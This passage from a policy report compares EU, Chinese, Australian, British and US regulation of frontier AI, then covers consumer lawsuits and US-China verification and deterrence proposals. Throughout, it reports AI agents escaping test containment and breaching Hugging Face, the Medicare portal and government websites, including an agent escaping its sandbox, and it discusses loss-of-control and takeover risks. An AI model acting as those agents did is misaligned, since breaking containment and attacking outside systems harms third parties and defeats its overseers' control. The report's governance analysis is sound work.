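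- report serious incidents,
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and intrusion.

A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, provides the details. It lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers must assess, along with cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to take these steps:

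1. Demand documents and information from the developer.
2. Evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough or if it suspects a systemic risk. It can ask for the source code and appoint outside experts.
3. Require the developer to follow the rules or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

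A company with sales of €30 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €900 million. Losing the European market would cost most large developers more than that, so the Commission's power to have a model withdrawn is probably the stronger threat. But the Commission has no intelligence service. It depends on what developers, hired experts and national governments choose or are required to tell it, and it would struggle to run classified tests of models for nuclear risks, as American agencies do.

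The first test of these powers came after runaway AI agents broke into other organizations over the summer. The incidents involve Hugging Face and three other companies. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the agents (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month. Two days later the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

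Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents got out during the companies' own tests. If a model was still unreleased at the time, its developer can argue that the exemption applies.

Two passages in the Act favor the Commission. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's servers were real-world systems. The Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that stem from a model's *development*, which would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The companies have a decent answer to the first point, since the Act defines real-world testing as a trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and they had meant to keep the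 agents inside. On that reading, a company would escape the law because its containment failed. That would be perverse, but courts sometimes accept such results when the text supports them.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a few weeks before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on August 2. The duties already applied in July, so the Commission can reasonably investigate, but OpenAI would have grounds to challenge a fine for anything it did before August 2.

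### China: approval before release

Chinese law treats AI safety as part of state security. The main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is also an office of the Communist Party. Its rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power or national unity. The rules are based on earlier laws about cybersecurity, data and personal information.

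A service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice this covers nearly every public chatbot. The developer sends its provincial cyberspace office a package that includes

- a report on its own security assessment,
- its terms of service,
- its rules for labeling training data,
- the list of keywords it blocks,
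- the questions it used to test the model.

Provincial officials then test the model themselves and pass the file to the CAC in Beijing. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials had visited AI companies' offices to run these tests, and that some models failed at first. The procedure is called filing, but it works as a license, because a company can't lawfully open its service to the public without completing it. The CAC had accepted 346 services by the end of March 2025.

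A Chinese technical document from 2024, which became a national standard in November 2025, sets the pass marks for chatbots. Developers need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When people check a random sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set of harmless questions, some about Chinese politics and history. The 5% limit is meant to stop developers from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive.

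These tests are more exact than anything in British or American law, but they mostly cover what a chatbot says. Eight of the 31 risks concern political and other forbidden content, nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest concern business ethics and personal rights. None specifically covers loss of control. The filing rules also exempt companies and research institutes that don't offer a service to the public, so they don't apply to a developer's internal tests.

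Loss of control gets more attention in official documents than in the filing tests. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee published the second version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It discusses the possibility of AI escaping human control and threatening human survival. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties.

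The 2026 documents are more practical. China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on January 1, contains the first article on AI in a Chinese law of that rank. The article commits the state to supporting algorithms and computing power, and in the same sentence calls for stronger risk monitoring and security supervision, but it doesn't mention loss of control. In March the national computer emergency team warned users that OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that runs on people's own computers, might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. This would be a very small-scale loss of control, which officials can do something about.

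The Chinese state also directs AI companies in ways that have little to do with safety rules. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and got a seat on its board. Large private companies usually have party committees, and the 2017 intelligence law requires every organization to assist intelligence work. Companies that find a flaw in their own network products must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. In April 2026 the state planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, even though Manus had moved to Singapore.

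Such powers would let Beijing stop a dangerous model quickly if it chose to. In 2021, regulators removed the ride-hailing company Didi's apps from Chinese app stores, and the next year they fined it 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), more than 4% of its annual sales, for data violations. Yet the state has let its leading AI developers publish the weights of their best models, and it controls what foreigners can do with those weights much less tightly than what its own public can ask a chatbot. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts these open-weight models among Britain's risks because they are cheap, easy to adopt and hard to control after release.

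This system does not cover military AI. Chinese law leaves the protection of military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces.

### Australia after the Medicare breach

In 2024 Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, but in December 2025 it dropped that plan and chose to rely on existing law and a new AI safety institute with about A$30 million in funding. An OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal in June 2026. By November the government was planning a crackdown, Information Age reported.

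The long delay before the government heard about the breach probably explains more of this change than the damage, which was minor. Australian privacy law requires organizations to report serious breaches of personal information they hold. The duty therefore falls on whoever runs the portal, who may not know about the breach. The company whose agent broke in has no clear duty to tell anyone. The breach has changed the government's plans, but Australia doesn't appear to have passed a new law by early December.

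### The arrangements compared

The attack on Hugging Face is a hard case for all of these systems because it began in a developer's own tests. Britain had no law that required OpenAI to report it, and China's filing rules would not have covered a Chinese developer in the same position. Only the EU has a law on frontier models that might apply, depending on how courts interpret the research exemption. The table includes the United States for comparison.

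| | Who tests | Who can block a release | Is military use covered? | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AISI, if the developer agrees | Nobody, under any law on frontier AI | No; the defense ministry sets its own rules | None specific to frontier models |
| European Union | The developer; the Commission can also run its own evaluation | Nobody in advance; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | No, if the use is exclusively military or for national security | Up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
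| China | The developer, then cyberspace officials | The CAC, for services offered to the public | No; the Central Military Commission sets the rules | Suspension, fines and, for crimes, prosecution |
| United States | CAISI and the NSA, if the developer agrees | Nobody through licensing, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | Under a separate policy, NSPM-11 | None for refusing a test; fines or prison for breaking export controls |

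## Does a security approach make AI safer?

By December 2026 the security approach had made the US government better informed about advanced models and quicker to act on what it learned. There is much less public evidence that this approach had made the models safer, partly because the officials who could supply that evidence keep it secret. Federal and state consumer lawyers, who have no security powers, had started demanding similar evidence through the courts.

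### What supporters expect to gain

Supporters of a security approach want AI safety to get some of the money that goes to defense. A House committee proposed $1 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, about 100 times CAISI's budget in mid-2025. Security agencies also hold secrets that testers need, such as those about nuclear weapons, and can act quickly. The Commerce Department got two of Anthropic's models taken offline in an evening, while the European Commission could not enforce its rules for models until a year after they took effect.

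Security also has support in both parties, which helps a program survive a change of president. When Trump's officials rewrote CAISI's duties in 2025, they kept the security tests and dropped the civil rights tests. This is probably the best evidence for the security approach, at least for dangers that count as security threats.

### How a race defeats rules

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Gilad Abiri makes the main case against a security approach. Lawmakers normally decide questions such as how long a safety review should last by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Abiri argues that talk of an AI race turns such choices into "binary questions of national survival". Hardly anyone would risk the nation's survival for a slightly better safety review, so opponents of a rule can win without showing that the rule is bad.

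Companies have used this argument too. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, partly on security grounds. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West having "lost deterrence" against China, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. Sankar could be right, but Palantir would probably sell more software if the Pentagon had fewer rules, which is a reason to ask for evidence.

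Abiri calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if all of these are true:

- A burst of speed gives a country a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Being first adds more to a country's security than hasty, lightly governed releases take away.

The evidence against a lasting lead is fairly good. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from unnamed models, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri also cites MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. That is weaker evidence because the best models were already near the top of the scale, with little room to pull ahead. But Raschka's measure still put the lag at only about three months in December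 2026.

Abiri's view of how rules affect competitiveness relies on studies of environmental regulation, which generally found small effects, but AI may be different. The only good American example so far is the 12 days GPT-5.6 spent with selected partners.

A supporter of racing can use the short lead to argue against Abiri. If the United States is only three months ahead, a 90-day review would use up the whole lead, and even GPT-5.6's 12 days would use about an eighth of it. So the argument depends on how valuable a lead is, which depends on what a country does with it. Anthropic used its lead with Mythos Preview to let defenders repair their software before attackers had similar tools. That was a benefit of being first, but Anthropic got it by holding the model back, as a safety rule might have required.

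China fits Abiri's argument less well. Its leaders also describe AI as a contest between great powers, and Abiri suggests that this helped persuade regulators to drop a blanket licensing requirement from their 2023 rules. But the regulators kept the security assessments and filings that determine which chatbots the public can use. A government can evidently believe it is in an AI race and still regulate heavily if it fears something else more, such as political speech it can't control.

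### Civil liberties

Security agencies can also use AI against the people they are supposed to protect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group, raises this concern in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Biden's 2024 memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI, listed high-impact uses that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum precautions for agencies. Its replacement, NSPM-11, has no such framework. EPIC also objects that the new memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", even though the law also protects many noncitizens.

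Defenders of NSPM-11 can reply that it forbids unlawful surveillance, and that a memorandum can't repeal the Constitution or an act of Congress. It also ordered a common strategy for managing AI risks, which could restore some of the lost precautions. This is a decent answer for conduct that is already illegal, but a ban on unlawful surveillance doesn't cover the lawful profiling of citizens that worried Anthropic's Dario Amodei. A president can ban such profiling without waiting for Congress.

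### Secrecy

Outside researchers often find flaws that a developer or an agency has missed, but they can't check a classified benchmark or a framework that officials won't publish. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists on Trump's June order therefore calls for independent assessment of models, and for published criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to the models.

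The best argument for secrecy is that some test results would help attackers. A report that explained exactly how a model had weakened a cipher would help others do the same. But this justifies hiding methods for a while much more than it justifies hiding results permanently. Security researchers who find a software flaw often give its maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. AISI published success rates, costs and caveats from its December test without explaining how to repeat the attacks. The June order lets American agencies decide what to share.

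### Checking the predictions

If the two sides are right about how a security approach works, they should have been able to predict different things about 2025 and 2026:

| | Supporters would expect | Critics would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Security worries add checks | Talk of a race removes them |
| Incidents | Officials hear about them sooner | The public hears later or never |
| Access to models | More expert testers get in | Only officials and chosen companies get in |
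| Money for testing | It grows along with security budgets | It goes to adopting AI instead |

American safety rules mostly shrank in 2025, as critics would expect. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement in January. In May the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China. After the ban failed, supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defense bill. A bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general opposed the provision in a letter, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left it out of the bill.

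A defense bill that abolishes safety rules is almost exactly what Abiri's theory predicts. Abiri's claim that the security argument is "nearly irresistible" fits less well, because Congress rejected that argument twice in a year and California added safety rules in September 2025. California's law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report the most serious incidents to the state.

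The federal government changed direction in 2026, when the Trump administration added the June order, the August framework and the September accord. Its officials kept talking about a race, and the maximum review shrank from 90 days to 30 after Trump expressed concern about America's lead over China. So race language seems to have weakened the new checks without preventing them. Mythos Preview and the summer's incidents probably did more to bring about the checks than any theory of security did.

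The record on disclosure supports both sides, because each side is talking about a different audience. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21, at most weeks after it happened, but Australia did not hear of the Medicare breach for about three months. At the end of September, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) described scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. In October, after Anthropic revealed that Claude had taken unintended actions on government websites, the Super Intelligence Force announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The task force has no obvious legal power to enforce the mandate.

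Officials also learned about the weaknesses in encryption months before the public did. Some delay was reasonable, since publishing the details early could have helped attackers. Delay is harder to justify for accidents, because an account of how an agent escaped its sandbox would mostly help other companies build better sandboxes.

Official testers in the United States gained access to more models in 2026. CAISI signed agreements with three more developers, and the NSA got a formal role. But Britain's AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days in September at the White House's request, which is the clearest case of security policy making testing worse. The federal measures gave independent researchers no right to examine anything. OpenAI voluntarily commissioned an outside report on the Hugging Face attack.

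Nobody outside government can properly check whether spending on testing rose, because the NSA's budget is secret and the United States has no clear public total. In Britain, AISI's planned budget fell slightly after its first year under the "security" name, though new money reported in the autumn may more than reverse that. The Pentagon's priorities fit the critics' prediction better, because it expanded its AI software very quickly while treating testing as an obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists warns against adopting AI "faster than we can test and govern".

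### Do security and safety provisions go together?

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scored 91 laws, bills and other policy documents on how closely they matched five goals, including safety and national security. A language model measured how close in meaning each document's overlapping 200-word passages were to written definitions, such as one for export controls. The closest passage set the document's score on that definition. The 20 documents the researchers chose as examples of safety policy averaged 53.3 out of 100 for safety and 54.7 for national security.

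The safety documents matched national security slightly better than they matched safety, but this is only limited evidence that the two go together. Cybersecurity counts toward both goals, so some overlap was inevitable. The scores also measure what a document discusses rather than what it requires, so a clause that exempts something can score as high as one that regulates it.

These scores can be misleading. The EU's AI Act scored 52.9 for national security even though it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for that purpose. The AI provisions of an American defense act scored almost the same, 52.7, for safety. Carvão and colleagues warn that their scores don't measure legal force. Their results support the claim that policymakers often discuss safety and security together, especially when discussing cyberattacks, but they don't show that adding a security provision to a bill strengthens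 its safety provisions.

### What ordinary law did in the same months

American consumer protection law bars companies from deceiving or unfairly harming their customers. It has no provisions specific to frontier models, but government lawyers used it heavily against AI companies in 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an investigation in the summer and later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The agency requested documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy in subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic told investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs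 its models. If it does lead to design changes, a consumer agency could influence frontier models without the power to approve their release.

But the FTC is only a partly separate route, because its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already blacklisted, warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Officials can use consumer law as well as security law to pursue a grudge, but a company can challenge an FTC demand in court without first having to overcome a claim of military necessity.

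State governments acted separately. Florida sued OpenAI first, in June, accusing it of hiding ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Eight more states sued on October 14, all but Arizona with Republican attorneys general (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed in November, so bipartisan support isn't unique to national security.

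The eight suits are mainly about harm to children and misleading claims about ChatGPT, but they also accuse OpenAI of creating rogue agents that hacked other companies. Some ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless someone can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). That goes much further than anything in Trump's June order. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and has found nothing else comparable to the July attack.

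These cases could take years. Attorneys general sued Meta in 2023, and in August 2026 the company agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children on its platforms, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A case against OpenAI that took as long would end in about 2029, when the models at issue would be badly out of date.

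California's suit against OpenAI comes closest to AI safety in the sense of preventing accidents. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta's office began investigating after the Hugging Face attack and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, though the two counts may use different definitions.

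Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas largely with public information and blog posts. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed reports and notified the organizations affected, and that the state is singling it out for a problem every major lab has found. Those are reasonable points, but they don't explain why OpenAI would withhold details from the state, if it did.

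California sued 118 days after OpenAI announced the attack, much slower than the Commerce Department, which imposed its ban in one evening. The fines may also be small, since 80 losses of control at $2,500 per violation would cost OpenAI $200,000, although a court could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. The demand for court-ordered changes matters more than the fines. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky.

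If California wins, a court could order changes to how OpenAI tests models before release. The August framework mostly doesn't cover the period before release, and the research exemption in the EU's rules may exclude it too. But consumer lawyers usually need a complaint or a public incident to start.

Another problem with deception claims is that a company can avoid them by promising less about safety. California's other main claim, that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, doesn't have this problem because it depends on the danger to the public rather than on what OpenAI said. But it is less certain to succeed, because courts have little experience applying nuisance law to software that escaped from a test.

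## Can rival states limit one another's AI development?

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents, but by early December 2026 neither had accepted a limit on what it may build. Strategists have proposed two stronger approaches. A state could threaten to sabotage any foreign project that looked like a bid for dominance, or rivals could sign a treaty and let inspectors check compliance. Both approaches depend on knowing what happens inside another country's data centers, which is much harder than locating the centers.

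### The fear of coming second

Governments are reluctant to accept limits mainly because they think falling behind is more dangerous than moving too fast. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led much of the American diplomacy on AI, said in November that keeping the lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

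Racing can be reasonable, depending on the risks. Suppose it reduces the chance of a rival dominating the world by 30 percentage points but raises the chance of losing control of AI by 10 points. Racing then makes sense only if domination by the rival would be at least a third as bad as losing control. Officials will race if they doubt that AI could escape control, or if they think defeat would be nearly as bad as extinction.

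Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that officials could come to accept a risk of 10% or more. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of that happening at three in a million, and a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher.

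If both governments race, both take the extra risk, and any lead may be short. Both might prefer to slow down together, but only if each could be confident that the other had slowed down.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their proposal is about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. (Trump's official term "super intelligence" covers any AI.) They argue that a country close to building superintelligence might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have a reason to wreck the project first, and a government that expects this has less reason to start.

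Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. An attacker could escalate in steps:

1. Spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Sabotage the project secretly, for example by getting an insider to corrupt the training data or by making chips fail more often.
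3. Openly launch cyberattacks on the data center or its power plant.
4. Bomb them.
5. Attack many data centers, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Threatening to attack a rival's AI projects can limit its AI development only if each side can see the other's most dangerous projects and knows which ones would provoke an attack. The projects also have to stay easy to damage, and the attacks must not grow into a war.

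The assumption that states can see one another's projects is probably the safest for now. Frontier data centers are enormous, and Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which it could probably keep out criminal gangs. But much American policy aims to improve security. NSPM-11, for instance, tells officials to help companies protect their models, which would leave China less sure of what the United States is building. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this tension between security and visibility. They would protect model weights from terrorists but think that trying to secure them against a superpower is implausible and would hurt American competitiveness.

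States would find it much harder to agree on what should provoke an attack. AI abilities can jump within months, as they did on Britain's Zero Energy hacking test, so a rival might not learn that a project had crossed a line until afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation steps in advance and leave ordinary AI services alone, but a data center can switch from serving customers to training a new model within a day.

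Training runs are unpredictable, so a saboteur can pass off an attack as a bug. This secrecy helps to delay a project but doesn't deter the developer, who will fix the supposed bug and try again. To deter the next attempt, the attacker must let the victim know who did it, and the victim may then retaliate.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missiles, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". *Superintelligence Strategy* had already partly answered this objection, arguing that burying a huge data center would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and that insiders could still sabotage it. It also recommends formal agreements not to fortify data centers, like the 1972 treaty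 in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses.

This answer is decent for bunkers but weak for software, because better cyber defenses cost far less than moving underground. The proposed agreements also weaken one of MAIM's main attractions, that it would need no lengthy treaty negotiations.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it requires a government to strike a nuclear-armed rival first, based on what its spies believe about a training run. Mutual assured destruction instead threatens retaliation for a nuclear attack, which nobody could miss. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges but only delayed the program. These cases suggest that a threatened state may do nothing, and that sabotage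 is more likely to delay a determined rival than to stop it.

### An inspection agency or a ban

The simplest agreement would be a promise by every country to pause AI development. Hendrycks and colleagues call such a treaty "toothless" without verification, because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work.

Serious treaty proposals start with chips because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips are each handled by only one to three companies.

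Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Countries would regulate their own developers, and the agency would check that they did so properly and help share the benefits of AI. A Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would stop countries without certified rules from importing the best chips.

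*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes much further. The institute wants the world to stop building toward superintelligence until someone knows how to do it safely.

| | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Safe and secure frontier training | A halt on progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades |
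| Training rules | Extra scrutiny from about 10²⁶ operations | Approval and monitoring above 10²²; a ban above 10²⁴ |
| Chips | A registry with random audits | No more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites |
| Inspections | Data center audits, starting with trials | Continuous physical access to the chips at first |
| Penalties | No advanced chips | No chips, sanctions, visa bans and, if needed, disruption of the project |
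| Starting point | Allied governments' testing institutes | A council led by the United States and China |

The ban would start at a hundredth of the computing that triggers Belfield's extra scrutiny. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 20 times as much computing as the ban would allow, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another at that scale.

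Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing makes a model dangerous. Better algorithms also make models more capable with the same amount of computing, so the plan would restrict research on frontier AI too, and use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance. This restriction is probably the hardest part of the plan to enforce, since a researcher can work out an algorithm on a whiteboard.

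They acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful technology and the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and currently has no political support. It could also create some openings for authoritarian governments, though they think the current path creates more. They want every country included because they estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

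Belfield's plan is less demanding, but it relies on countries wanting American chips enough to accept inspections. That was a fair assumption in 2024. China, the country that matters most, has since restricted imports of chips that Washington was willing to sell, so access to American chips may no longer persuade it to accept inspections.

### When cheating pays

A country that signs a treaty still has to decide whether to keep it. Suppose that cheating gains it *G* if nobody notices and costs it *L* if somebody does, and that the chance of detection is *p*. On average, cheating is worth

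(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*,

which is positive only while *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* is 4 and *L* is 6, the threshold is 4/10, or 40%. With a 30% chance of detection, the country gains 1 on average by cheating. With a 50% chance, it loses 1.

Heavier penalties lower the detection rate needed to deter cheating. If *L* rises to 12, a 25% chance of detection is enough. But a government that thinks secret superintelligence would let it dominate the world might put *G* at 54, and with *L* still at 6, inspectors would need to catch it 90% of the time. The formula also leaves out the fear of coming second. A government that expects its rival to cheat also expects to lose by complying, which raises the required detection rate further.

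*L* also depends on whether other countries would actually punish a cheater. If they would rather protect their trade with it, *L* is small no matter how good the inspectors are.

The chance of detection grows over time. If inspectors have a 10% chance of noticing a secret project in any month, they have a 41% chance of noticing it within five months, just above the threshold in the first example.

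### What verification could achieve now

How long a secret project would take depends on the treaty's limit and on how many chips a country can hide. SemiAnalysis's estimate of smuggling into China implies at least 750,000 restricted chips. If China hid 1% of them, it would have 7,500 chips, each about as fast as an H100. Running at full theoretical speed, they would take about five months to perform 10²⁶ operations, Belfield's threshold. They would reach 10²⁴, where Scher and colleagues' ban begins, in about a day and a half.

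A strict limit is therefore much easier to break in secret, unless inspectors have already found nearly all the chips. That explains the rule about 16 H100s. Together, these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, even at full speed.

The three proposals suggest several ways to check on chips:

| Method | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
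|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity use | Large undeclared data centers | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Location checks built into chips | Roughly where a chip is, to within tens or hundreds of kilometers | Older chips without the feature, and who is using them |
| Coded messages that an idle chip must answer in time | Whether a chip is busy | What a busy chip is computing |
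| Tamper-evident cameras | Whether declared chips are still there | Chips that nobody declared |
| Inspectors on site | Whether chips are training a new model or running an old one | Hidden sites, and research done elsewhere |

Together these methods could probably detect a very large new training site, particularly if chipmakers reported every sale. They couldn't yet support a total ban, because nobody has a full list of the chips already sold, and a country might spread its training across many small sites.

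Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI models could eventually inspect data centers. A model would read a center's code and commands on site, then report only whether the owner had broken the rules, so no human inspector would see any secrets. They call this speculative, and both countries would first have to trust the same model.

Rival states would also have to trust any monitoring features built into chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for chips. Beijing might accept such features if it helped design and test them, but it is very unlikely to accept a tracker that only Washington can read.

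### The United Nations and the AI summits

No UN body can inspect a data center or limit what a country trains. The General Assembly passed an American-drafted resolution on safe AI in March 2024, but its resolutions aren't binding. In August 2025 it created a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose work excludes military AI. A December 2024 resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to 3 but did not lead to a treaty within two years.

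The AI summits initially focused more on safety. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the United States and China both signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul the next year, 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. But in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a statement that China accepted. The organizers also changed the name from the "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to the "AI Impact Summit" in 2026.

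The summits produced an international scientific report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and helped connect national testing institutes. Belfield hoped this work would lead to an inspection agency. That now looks unlikely in the near future, because Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Meanwhile, China is building its own network. It formed AI partnerships with 28 mostly poorer countries at a Shanghai conference in July, Asia Times (2026) reported.

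### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Biden's officials met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Talks on AI resumed only after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, where they discussed AI regulation and agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The summit's other main result, a Board of Trade, appeared to exclude AI, advanced chips and military technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*.

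Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20 and kept export controls off the agenda. Under the proposal, the two countries would warn each other of AI incidents. Both governments accepted it during Xi's visit to Washington that week. They also scheduled another round of AI talks for November and agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

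Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). This could be useful because inspectors from two countries can't enforce a common limit if they measure models differently. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026)) that talks would also give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. China presumably hopes to learn the same about the United States.

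Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions". These promises differ in scope, since a drone that chose and destroyed a truck by itself would break the first but probably not the second. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says only that Xi called for AI to stay under human control, and doesn't mention an agreement on military decisions. Outsiders couldn't verify either promise, because a strike looks the same whether a person or a program approved it.

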